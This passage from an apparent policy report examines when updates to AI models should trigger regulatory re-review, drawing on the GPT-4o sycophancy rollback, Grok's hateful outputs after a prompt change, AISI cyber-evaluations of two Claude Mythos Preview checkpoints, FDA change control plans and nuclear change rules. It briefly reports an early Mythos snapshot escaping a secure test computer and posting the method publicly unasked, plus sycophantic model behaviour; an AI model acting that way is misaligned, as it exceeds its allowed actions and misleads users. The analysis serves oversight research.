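| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 | −0.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 | −3.05 |

The new version also made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures. The company still rated it as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and kept the same safeguards, so a trigger based on those ratings would have had no effect.

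If a two-point drop had been enough to reopen the approval, three of the five tests would have reopened it. With a five-point limit, none would have. Statistical tests can show whether a drop is larger than chance would produce, but not how large a drop is acceptable. That depends on how much decline in the quality of health advice people should accept in exchange for less flattery, which is partly a question of values.

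Whether an office would have seen an improvement in factual accuracy also depends on which version it had last examined. The October 29 version made more factual errors than its immediate predecessor, the October 7 version, but fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model.

A trigger based on change can also leave an existing problem in place. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025, and the rollback only restored the previous version. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o, though the allegations don't single out the April update. If an earlier version was already too agreeable, a later one could be just as agreeable without activating the trigger, so a license would need a minimum standard as well as a limit on change.

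Infobae reports that, according to Mixed, a site that covers AI, OpenAI's announcement of the October update gave no comparative results for the reduction in flattery. That measure would matter most for this update, and it is missing from the public evidence. Outsiders can therefore see some of the change's drawbacks but not how well it worked.

The written standard for a model's behavior can also change. In October 2026, OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules from its Model Spec and said that tone should adapt to each person's preferences, according to Tom's Guide. If a license had defined acceptable behavior by reference to the Model Spec, its requirements would have changed too.

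### Measuring the format instead of the skill

Worries about undisclosed changes in behavior predate the sycophancy case. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On one set of programming problems, the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

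Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that much of this drop came from the format of the answers. The June version had started wrapping its code in the marks that make a chat window display it as a separate block. The original researchers had submitted the whole answer as a program, marks included, so it failed even if the code was correct.

They made a similar point about the mathematics test, which asked whether numbers were prime. Every number tested in the first version of the paper was prime, so a model that had switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "not prime" would seem to have lost an ability it may never have had.

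The criticism weakens the claim about GPT-4's coding skill, but the model's behavior did change. A licensing office interested in coding ability would have had a false alarm, but the new marks could have suddenly broken a company's software if it ran GPT-4's code automatically.

### Grok: the same weights with different instructions

A trigger tied to new weights would also miss changes made through the system prompt. On July 7, 2025, xAI changed some of the code that feeds instructions to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. During the 16 hours the change was live, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting from users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation.

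The new code had accidentally added a set of old instructions to the prompt. xAI's engineers ran experiments, including tests with parts of the instructions removed, and identified three lines that were responsible. These instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone and context of a user's post, and to reply like a human. Together they led Grok to follow the views already in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused or answered responsibly. xAI deleted the instructions and reorganized the system.

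xAI says that it normally tests the language model first and then tests the whole bot, including its prompt. The old instructions reached the public anyway. Jewish Insider obtained a letter in which the company's head of legal affairs told members of Congress that the posts came from the code change and not from the underlying model. If a license covered only the model, a company could make the same argument to its regulator, and it might be right.

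There is some reason to think the model played a part. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said his team had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to News From The States. Both explanations could be partly true, since a prompt can only bring out what training has made possible. The same lines might have done little harm in a differently trained model.

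Publishing prompts would not have been enough to catch the problem. Willison, a programmer who follows these models closely, found that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history, which the company was updating by hand. A behavior trigger could have caught the change without anyone knowing about the line, if a test included posts like the ones Grok was answering.

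### Defining a material change by its outcomes

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, suggests a legal definition that doesn't depend on which part of a system changed. He is writing about US government agencies that use AI to make decisions, not about licenses for AI developers. He asks when an update to an agency's AI amounts to a change in the rule it applies. Agencies generally have to follow a public procedure to change a rule, and he doesn't want them to avoid this by retraining a model.

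He considers a change material if it significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned. If the AI helps decide applications for disability benefits, the first check is whether the approval rate moves by more than a threshold the agency set in advance. Suppose the rate is 40% and the threshold is two percentage points. An update that raises the rate to 43% would presumptively be material even if it altered very few weights, while a complete retraining that left the rate at 40.5% might not be.

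Caputo treats the approval-rate threshold as one part of judging whether an update is material, because the rate alone could hide important changes. An update might leave the overall rate unchanged while one group's approvals fall and another's rise. The updated model might rely on medical evidence where the old one relied on work history, which would affect how applicants should present their cases. Moving to a different kind of model might also call for more scrutiny.

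After a material change, the agency would have to update its file on the system, notify the public and explain the expected effects. This is less work than making a new rule, and Caputo would scale it to the importance of the change. Other updates would go into a log, because requiring the full procedure every time would freeze the technology.

The safest way for an agency to measure the effect is to run the old and new versions on the same set of past cases, because approval rates can also rise when more deserving people apply. Caputo recommends a constant set of cases for detecting changes in reasoning, and the same method would work for outcomes.

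The idea is harder to apply to ChatGPT than to a benefits office, which already counts its approvals and refusals. A chatbot has no single outcome to count. A regulator could count how often it endorses a plan to stop taking medication, but only if someone had thought to check for that before the update. User satisfaction is easier to measure, but it would have been a poor choice in April 2025 because the users who tried the new GPT-4o seemed to like it.

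## Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview at the UK AI Security Institute

Hacking is easier to score than flattery, because an attack on a practice network either reaches its goal or doesn't. In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, twice measured how well Claude Mythos Preview could hack. Anthropic had decided against a general release of the model, largely because of its hacking ability. AISI tested a different checkpoint under the same name each time and got noticeably different results.

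### The practice network

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts inside the network and has to copy data from a protected database, an attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that reuses AISI's data, describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, which let evaluators see how far a failed attempt got.

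In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

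Both networks are easier to attack than most real ones because they have no active defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore doesn't claim that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI disclosed that this checkpoint was newer and stronger, but not what Anthropic had changed or how much more training the checkpoint had received. It noted that a notable jump in ability doesn't always require a new model release.

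### Which version the partners had

Anthropic gave the stronger version of Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The research organization Epoch AI distinguishes an "early" checkpoint from an "April" version, and says that Anthropic gave the April version to the partners on April 7 and that AISI tested it later. Confusingly, AISI's April results are for the early checkpoint. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* also reports that the partners received the checkpoint that succeeded 6 times out of 10.

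AISI got access to the newer checkpoint only after publishing its first results, so for some weeks those results described a weaker model than the one in use.

In its system card for Mythos Preview, also dated April 7, Anthropic reports that an outside tester, which it doesn't name, had tried "an early snapshot" on several practice networks. The snapshot completed a corporate network that no other model had completed and failed on an industrial one, which strongly suggests that the tester was AISI. Anthropic concluded that the failure on the industrial network put a limit on how large the improvement was. But the version it gave partners that day later completed Cooling Tower three times. Anthropic did warn that the results were a lower bound, because the model was still improving when it reached the token limit. That warning would have led readers to think about larger token budgets, and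 probably not about a better checkpoint.

The shared name also confused the public argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. The early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so people who called the two models equal were right about the version they were discussing. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In its May update on the program, Anthropic cited AISI's result on both networks and didn't mention the two checkpoints.

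### Whether six out of ten is better than three

The same checkpoint can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the gap between six completions and three could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, calculates how likely a gap at least this large would be if the two checkpoints were equally capable.

The test assumes that the two checkpoints are equally good, so the 9 completions AISI saw in 20 attempts could have fallen anywhere among the 20. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 attempts into two groups of ten, and in 68,332 of them (37%, or p = 0.37), the completions split at least as unevenly as 6 to 3, in either direction. Researchers usually want p below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant. With the older checkpoint at 3 of 10, the newer one would have needed at least 9 of 10 to meet that threshold.

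Luck could easily explain the gap (p = 0.37), but the checkpoints may still differ in ability, since a real doubling would often give the same figures. The rest of the evidence suggests a real improvement. If the early checkpoint also failed ten times on Cooling Tower, and the calculation combines both networks, the chance of so large a gap arising by luck falls to about 7%. Epoch AI's index, which draws on many more tasks, separates the two versions more clearly.

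### How many attempts would settle it

Suppose the true completion rates are 30% and 60%. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which means that a test should detect a real change of the given size four times out of five. For this change, that takes about 42 attempts with each checkpoint:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 42) + 0.84 × √((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 42) ≈ 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30

The first part of the sum is the threshold a measured gap has to exceed. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate of 45% (the average of the two rates), a gap of more than 21 percentage points would appear by chance in only about 5% of comparisons. The second part is a safety margin. If the true gap is 30 points, the measured gap will be larger in some trials and smaller in others, and a 9-point margin is enough for it to exceed the threshold 80% of the time. Fisher's test is a little stricter and would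 require closer to 50 attempts.

At AISI's budget, 42 attempts on one network could use 4.2 billion tokens per checkpoint. Detecting a smaller change, such as a rise from 30% to 35%, would take about 1,400 attempts with each version, so small gains could add up unnoticed, as small losses could with Composer.

Evaluators can learn more from each attempt by recording how many steps the model completed as well as whether it finished, since an attempt that ends at step 31 is much better than one that ends at step 5. They can also use sequential tests, which require fewer attempts because evaluators can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

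### Missing a real change or reopening for noise

A licensing office has to turn such results into a rule, and any rule will sometimes be wrong. The table compares three rules for a model that completes the attack 30% of the time. The next version's rate either stays at 30% or rises to 60%, and the office aims to reopen the approval only if the rate has risen.

| Rule | Reopens when nothing changed | Misses a real doubling |
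|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts each; reopen if the new version completes at least 3 more | 11% | 40% |
| 10 attempts each; reopen if Fisher's test gives p below 0.05 | under 1% | 88% |
| 42 attempts each; reopen if the gap clears the 21-point bar | about 2.5% | 20% |

The usual scientific standard is meant to stop researchers from reporting effects that aren't there, but with ten attempts it misses almost nine out of ten real doublings.

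If an office misses a real doubling in the number of attacks a model succeeds at, the safeguards and the list of permitted users stay the same. That may be tolerable when the users are 50 or so security teams that Anthropic selected, and the extra ability probably helps them find more flaws. The same mistake would be much worse with a model open to the public.

Reopening a review because of noise wastes examiners' time and delays useful updates, including safety fixes. At Cursor's maximum of 144 Composer checkpoints in 30 days, the rule in the top row would produce about 16 false alarms a month even if Composer never improved. So an office should probably accept more false alarms for a widely available model with dangerous abilities, and fewer for a model that only a few trusted organizations can use.

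### The tested version and the shipped one

Tested and shipped versions have differed before. In December 2024, for example, outside testers of OpenAI's o1 had near-final checkpoints. This happens mostly because careful testing takes weeks and the developer keeps training in the meantime.

For Mythos Preview, as later for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took its results from the final snapshot by default. But it ran the automated chemical and biological weapons tests on several snapshots, including a version without safeguards, and reported the highest score for each test. This guards against happening to test only a weak snapshot, and a regulator could reasonably require it.

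Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, takes longer. So do uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Anthropic ran both on an earlier snapshot without safeguards. It argued that the snapshot's dangerous abilities were comparable to the released model's because the two scored similarly on the automated tests.

This shortcut is sensible, but it depends on automated tests that can still detect an improvement, and in cybersecurity it might well have failed. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, in every trial, so Cybench could not have shown that a later checkpoint was better. AISI had a similar problem with its shorter tasks, because Mythos Preview completed the six longest of them every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens.

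METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, also tested an early version during a limited period in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval is so wide that the estimate for a considerably better checkpoint could fall inside it.

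An older snapshot can also behave worse than the released model. Anthropic staff had been using early versions widely since February 24, six weeks before the partners got access, and some of those versions behaved recklessly. A tester asked one of them to break out of a secure test computer. It did, and then posted details of how it had done so on public websites without being asked. Anthropic writes that all the severe incidents of this kind involved earlier versions, and that it changed the training in response. Someone who tested only an early snapshot would therefore have underestimated the released model's hacking ability and overestimated its recklessness.

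### Which trigger the case supports

A model crosses an absolute threshold when it shows that it can do a particular thing. If the threshold had been completing The Last Ones, the early checkpoint would already have crossed it, and the newer one would have changed nothing. If it had been completing Cooling Tower, only the newer checkpoint would have crossed it. One completion is enough to cross such a threshold, so there is no need to compare two completion rates.

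Failure is harder to interpret, because a model with a true completion rate of 26% would still fail ten attempts in a row about one time in 20. An office would also have to set a fixed token budget, because AISI expects scores to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens.

A trigger based on relative gains would catch a model that had already crossed a threshold and kept improving. Anthropic's safety policy has a rule of this kind. When the company releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last published risk report, it must explain how the new model changes the analysis. Mythos Preview was so far ahead of Opus 4.6 that the rule clearly applied. But the phrase contains no number, so Anthropic has to use its judgment, which would have been much harder with the two Mythos checkpoints. Relative gains also can't be measured once a model gets full marks on the tests.

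The case most strongly supports testing each released checkpoint afresh against absolute thresholds. This would have prevented the most serious mistake, which was inferring a limit on what the partners' model could do from a weaker model's failure. It also takes far fewer attempts than a reliable comparison between versions. If a checkpoint can complete an attack 30% of the time, ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. An apparent gain over the previous version would be a reason to run more attempts before deciding whether to reopen the approval.

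This would be practical for a developer that releases a few models a year. For Composer, it could mean 1,440 attempts a month on one network, so an office could test only some of the checkpoints.

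## How the FDA approves medical AI that will change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been working on a version of this problem since 2019, because companies that sell medical software also want to keep retraining it. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA lets a company make listed changes without applying again, as long as each one passes the tests described in the plan. An office that could not examine 144 Composer checkpoints a month might be able to examine one plan that covers them.

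### From locked algorithms to approved plans

In its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process, so it could read the same scan differently in March than in January. The AI software the FDA had authorized by then was typically locked.

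A "locked" algorithm doesn't change with use and gives the same result each time it receives the same input. A chatbot with frozen weights meets the first condition but usually not the second, because it picks its words partly at random. For approvals, the first condition matters more.

Under the existing rules, a company needed a new review whenever retraining significantly affected a device's performance or safety. The FDA proposed that companies could instead describe their changes in advance. One document would define a "region of potential changes" around the original device, and another would explain how the company would make those changes safely. The agency had already tried reviewing such plans for several genetic sequencing tests, but it thought it might need new legal powers to carry out the whole proposal.

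Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, a change that would normally need a new application doesn't need one if it is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. The law isn't limited to AI, and the FDA has also drafted guidance on such plans for medical devices in general.

The FDA published its final guidance for AI two years later, as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). By then the agency had reviewed real plans, most of them for devices that use machine learning. The August 2025 version now on its website, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts. The guidance isn't binding, so a company can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

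### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the company expects from it. The FDA recommends that the company include only a limited number of specific changes that it can test. The company also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the updates, and whether every copy will get the same updates.

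The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result, update the devices and inform users. It includes acceptance criteria, the results a change must achieve before release. The company must also keep its test data separate from its training data, because a model can improve on cases it has already seen without improving on new ones.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together. OpenAI suspected that the changes in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o were harmful only in combination. The assessment is meant to address this possibility, but the manufacturer writes it before making any of the changes, and so can only predict how they will interact.

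The FDA therefore approves the device together with its plan. The agency treats the plan as one of the device's technological characteristics and cites the plan's title and version number in the authorization letter. If it finds problems with the plan that the company can't resolve, it may still authorize the device once the company withdraws the plan.

### A patient monitor that its maker may retrain

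The FDA illustrates the process with hypothetical devices. One is software for intensive care units that reads signals such as blood pressure and heart activity and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan lets the company retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, as long as the model's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it catches) stays within a set margin of the original device's.

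The agency leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original device catches 90% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. The company tests the original and the retrained model on the same 1,000 recorded emergencies. The original catches 900 and the retrained model catches 895. They disagree on 45 cases, of which the original alone catches 25 and the retrained model alone catches 20. The measured loss is half a point, but a different 1,000 emergencies would give a slightly different figure. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the loss is

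0.5 + 1.96 × (√45 / 1000) × 100 ≈ 0.5 + 1.3 = 1.8 points

which is inside the margin. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the company can release the update, change the label, tell users and file the records. With only 400 emergencies and the same proportions, the upper end would be about 2.6 points, and the update would fail. The supply of fresh test cases therefore limits how often the company can update the monitor.

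In another scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, while its sensitivity and false alarm rate are unchanged. The company wants to advertise the new ability, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the company has to apply again.

### What falls outside a plan

By law, a change made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also expects plans to leave out most changes to a device's indications (the conditions and patients it is for), because these changes are difficult to assess in advance. It was more open to them in 2019, when it suggested that a plan might let software move from spotting early signs of a disease to helping doctors make a definite diagnosis.

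The other examples show how narrow the permitted changes are. Software that analyzes skin lesions can move to new smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's specifications, but not to a heat-sensing camera. The company can't turn it from a tool for doctors into an app for patients. Software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays can't be extended to detect collapsed lungs, even if it does both equally well. Any of the excluded changes might be an improvement, but the FDA would not have reviewed a way of testing it.

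A plan is for changes significant enough to need a review and predictable enough to specify years ahead. Minor changes don't belong in one, because a company can already make them without a new application and only has to document them.

### When an update fails its tests

In the plan, a company must commit to recording any failed test and not releasing the change. It can repeat the test only if it investigates and finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment. Without this rule, a company could keep testing a mediocre update until it passed by luck.

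If a change fails under the plan, the company can keep selling the current version or apply for authorization of the changed device or a changed plan. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) likewise says the August 2025 guidance requires a new submission for a change that isn't in the plan or can't meet its methods or criteria.

A company has to follow the method in its plan, even if the retrained software performs well. The FDA gives the example of software that recommends ventilator settings. The company retrains it for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to use a different reference standard from the one it promised. A reference standard is the best available way of establishing a patient's true condition, such as the agreed judgment of several specialists, and evaluators score the software against it. Because the company changed the standard, it needs a new application, even though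 the plan included retraining for those patients.

If a company departs from its plan and still sells the device, the device generally becomes adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court. OpenAI was not bound by such a plan in April 2025, and it decided how much its testers' doubts should count only after it had seen the good scores. With a plan, a company has to decide such questions before it sees any results.

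However, the FDA doesn't check each result. The company produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it on file. In its next application, the company summarizes the changes it has made, and the agency doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate. The FDA saves work largely by trusting the company to do it, and fear of an inspection helps keep the company honest.

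### Which version to compare with

Many devices reach the market through a process called a 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. If the predicate has a change plan, the 2022 law requires the company to compare its device with the version the FDA cleared, without any changes later made under the plan. Otherwise a new device could qualify by resembling a version whose test results the FDA had never seen.

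For updates under a plan, the FDA recommends comparing the new version with both the original device and the last modified one. Suppose a regulator wants to reopen an approval whenever some measured ability rises by 10%, and each update raises it by 3%:

| Version | Score | Change from the previous version | Change from the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 100.0 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 103.0 | 3% | 3.0% |
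| Update 2 | 106.1 | 3% | 6.1% |
| Update 3 | 109.3 | 3% | 9.3% |
| Update 4 | 112.6 | 3% | 12.6% |

The score rises 43% over twelve updates without a review if each update is compared with the previous version, because no single change reaches 10%. Comparing each update with the approved version instead triggers a review at the fourth update.

Small losses can add up in the same way, as they could with Composer. Researchers who study medical AI call this bio-creep.

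Comparing only with the original has a different weakness. If retraining raises the monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 95% and a later update lowers it to 91%, the monitor is still better than the original. But nurses who rely on the 95% version will miss emergencies that it would have caught. Only a comparison with the previous version detects the drop, so the FDA has good reason to ask for both comparisons.

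Bad updates also get through because developers often try many candidates and judge the best one on the same data they used to choose it. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested a simple rule that accepted any improvement on the validation data. Across five collections of prediction tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were false improvements, meaning they were equal to or worse than the old model on data set aside from the start. False improvements made up 38% to 64% of the updates that had gained half a point or less on the validation data, and at most 4% of those that had gained more than 2 points.

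Sunaryono then tested a stricter rule that chooses the update on one part of the data, tests it on another, and accepts it only if the lower confidence limit of the gain exceeds a minimum. False improvements fell to at most 1.7% of accepted updates. The medical evidence is thinner, since the study covered 12 clinical tasks from six sources and used past data. Still, it supports the FDA's suggestion that companies explain in their plans how they will prevent bias if they reuse test data.

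Once the FDA clears a new application for an updated device, that version can serve as the predicate for the next one, so performance could also drift in small steps over a long series of clearances. A fixed minimum level of performance would limit the total loss, and so would a certificate that tracked cumulative loss across updates.

### Software that learns in use

The FDA has said that it will consider plans that let software update itself, that these are more complex, and that companies may find it helpful to limit how far the software can change. When the guidance came out in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices then on the market were locked. Some may have changed since.

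Plans can also allow different copies of a device to change in different ways, which is what worries Wilf-Townsend. The company must explain which local conditions would justify a local version, such as a version of the ventilator software that learns from one hospital's patients. The label must describe site-specific changes, and if a device carries a unique identifier, a new version needs a new identifier. These rules make it possible to trace which version a hospital has, but the FDA approves the method of making local versions without examining each one.

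The same training method can produce a good model on one run and a bad one on the next. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) repeated each of 36 training recipes 59 times, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training data. With one recipe, most runs scored about 0.97 at detecting false answers, but about one in five fell below the required level, and some did little better than guessing. The average score would have hidden these failures. None of the 300 fine-tuned models in their survey came with a report of how often training had failed.

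This is a reason to test every new version, as FDA plans require, even after a regulator has approved the training method. A regulator could also ask how often training runs fail. If 59 runs all succeed, a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs would fail (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Training 59 times is affordable for a small medical classifier but not for a leading language model.

### Whether a plan could cover a general-purpose model

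An FDA plan depends on a stated intended use and a reference standard, and a general-purpose model has neither. The patient monitor is meant to detect instability, so the FDA can tell whether a change keeps it within that purpose. People use ChatGPT for legal letters, homework and medical advice, so there is no single purpose to check an update against. The monitor's reference standard is whether the patient was unstable, which doctors can often establish. There is no agreed right answer when someone asks ChatGPT whether to leave their job.

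When the patient monitor learned to predict instability, the company went back to the FDA because it wanted to advertise the new ability. A developer would not want to advertise that its model had become better at writing malware, so a system that relies on new claims to trigger review would often miss the changes that matter most.

Narrower AI products fit this approach better. Cursor Tab only suggests code edits, so Cursor could write a plan for retraining it on accepted and rejected suggestions, although acceptance is a poor reference standard for whether the code was right. A plan for Composer would be harder to write, because making an agent generally better at coding isn't a specific enough goal to test.

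A plan for a general-purpose model could instead cover only named hazards. The developer of the fictional Heron could retrain the model however and whenever it liked, provided that every version still refused requests for help with nerve agents and couldn't break into the practice network. Intended use would no longer matter. The reference standards would be much clearer, since a chemist can judge whether an answer would help make a weapon, and an attack on a network either succeeds or fails. The office could compare each version with both the licensed version and the previous one.

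This would work for several of Heron's changes. Compression to 4 bits would pass. The later fine-tuning would fail if the tests included requests from people claiming to be teachers. The network scanner would also fail if the plan required testing the whole system, not only the model.

But an FDA plan lists the changes that a company may make, and other significant changes need a review, whereas a hazard plan lists the outcomes that a developer must avoid and permits everything else, including harms that nobody thought of. The sycophantic GPT-4o and the compressed Heron, with its slightly worse drug doses, would both have passed any plan that named only weapons and cyberattacks.

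Passing a hazard test is also less convincing. Each recorded emergency that the patient monitor catches is direct evidence that it works, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that a model can't hack, as the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview showed on Cooling Tower. The tests would also need replacing as models improved. The FDA's guidance explains how a company can apply to change its own plan, but an office that licensed AI models would need the power to add a hazard or a harder test itself, because developers would have little reason to ask for one.

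## Change rules for nuclear plants and road vehicles

A company with an FDA change plan has to describe its changes before it makes them. A nuclear plant operator couldn't describe in advance all the changes it will make over several decades, such as replacing pumps, rewriting procedures and swapping old controls for digital ones. US regulations instead require the operator to answer a list of questions about each change as it comes up. Carmakers have a related problem because they update the software of cars they have already sold. United Nations rules deal with this mainly by tracking which software each approval covers.

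### How a nuclear operator screens a change

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a plant based on its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant's equipment, what the equipment must be able to do, the accidents the designers considered, and the calculations showing that the plant would cope with them. The operator keeps the report up to date.

Under 10 CFR 50.59, an operator may change the plant or procedures described in the plant's safety analysis report without asking the NRC, provided the change doesn't require an amendment to the technical specifications and doesn't meet any of eight criteria. The technical specifications are operating limits written into the license. The rule's current text is in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*.

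*Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2016) describes how operators apply the rule. They first check whether the change affects the technical specifications or falls under some other regulation. Staff then screen the change by deciding whether it could adversely affect what a safety system is designed to do. If it couldn't, they write down why and go ahead. If it could, they evaluate the change in writing against the eight criteria.

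In the audit's example, an operator wanted to install a flood outlet device that would affect equipment used to shut the reactor down safely, so the rule could apply. The operator's staff screened the device and concluded that it needed no full evaluation. NRC inspectors later read the records and agreed.

Very few changes need an evaluation after screening. NRC staff estimated in 2015 that each reactor goes through about 475 screenings and 5 evaluations a year. Each site needs an NRC amendment because of the criteria alone only about once in ten years. Nationwide, there were about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year, far more than the NRC could have reviewed in advance.

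### The eight criteria and the word "minimal"

The operator must get a license amendment before making a change that would:

1. make an accident covered by the safety report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
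5. create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any in the report;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold radioactive material in;
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the report used to establish the plant's safety.

Until 1999 the standard was stricter. An operator needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question" (NRC, 1999). A change involved one if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased" (NRC, 1998). Read literally, this covers any increase. Suppose a replacement valve fails once in 990 uses instead of once in 1,000. The operator would need NRC approval under the old wording, but could probably call the increase minimal under the new wording and install the valve.

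The NRC also rewrote the rule because operators had been applying the old criteria inconsistently. But the new rule doesn't define "minimal", and the Inspector General found that inspectors still struggled with the term 17 years later. One inspector with more than ten years' experience had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to find out what "more than minimal" meant. The NRC office in charge of the guidance thought it was the best available on the subject.

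The eighth criterion is meant to stop an operator from making a worse plant look safe by changing the calculation. NRC staff held that an operator must analyze the plant before and after a change with the same valid method, and can't compare an old result from one method with a new result from another. An AI developer who tests an old model with a small token budget and a new one with a large budget makes the same mistake, although in that case the new model would look more dangerous than it is.

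The rule is weaker against slow drift. Operators measure each change against the safety report "as updated", which includes the results of earlier changes. Many minimal increases could therefore add up, as they can when a company compares a medical device only with its previous version. The seventh criterion limits the total drift, at least for the radiation barriers, because an operator needs an amendment to exceed or change a design limit.

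### Checking the operator's judgment

In most cases, the operator alone decides that a change needs no approval. The main safeguard is that it must document these decisions. When an operator evaluates a change and makes it without a license amendment, it must record its reasons in writing and keep the records of changes to the plant until the license ends. It must also send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

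NRC staff planned to stop reviewing those summaries in October 2016, and managers told the Inspector General that inspections would be enough. Inspectors visit the plants and read a sample of the screenings and evaluations.

The inspections did catch a mistake at Millstone, a plant in Connecticut. Its operator, Dominion, had removed severe line outage detection, a protection system described in the safety report. According to NRC's *Millstone 2 4Q/2014 Plant Inspection Findings*, Dominion's screening had concluded that the removal didn't need a full evaluation. The NRC disagreed after a special inspection in June and July 2014. NRC's *Millstone Power Station Units 2 and 3* (2015), a notice of violation sent in February 2015, cited Dominion for failing to get a license amendment. *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists the violation at Severity Level III, the third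 of four levels.

But by then the protection system was gone. The error also happened at the screening step, where about 99% of cases are settled and inspectors check only a sample. Nobody knows how many similar errors remain in records no inspector has opened.

In a second, more troubling case at Millstone, the NRC (2015) had investigated whether staff deliberately broke the rule when they changed documents about pumps and spent fuel. It considered one of the apparent violations willful, and the case ended in a settlement that committed the company to corrective actions. Self-screening has to deal with both honest mistakes and people who avoid asking for approval.

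It also needs experienced inspectors, and the NRC has been losing them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports above-normal attrition. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced" people.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would give operators more freedom. An operator could show that an increase is minimal by calculating how much the change adds to the estimated frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radiation, instead of arguing over what "minimal" means. The operator would need a risk model that the NRC had already accepted for another purpose, and would have to preserve the plant's safety margins and layers of protection. This option would apply only to the first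 two criteria.

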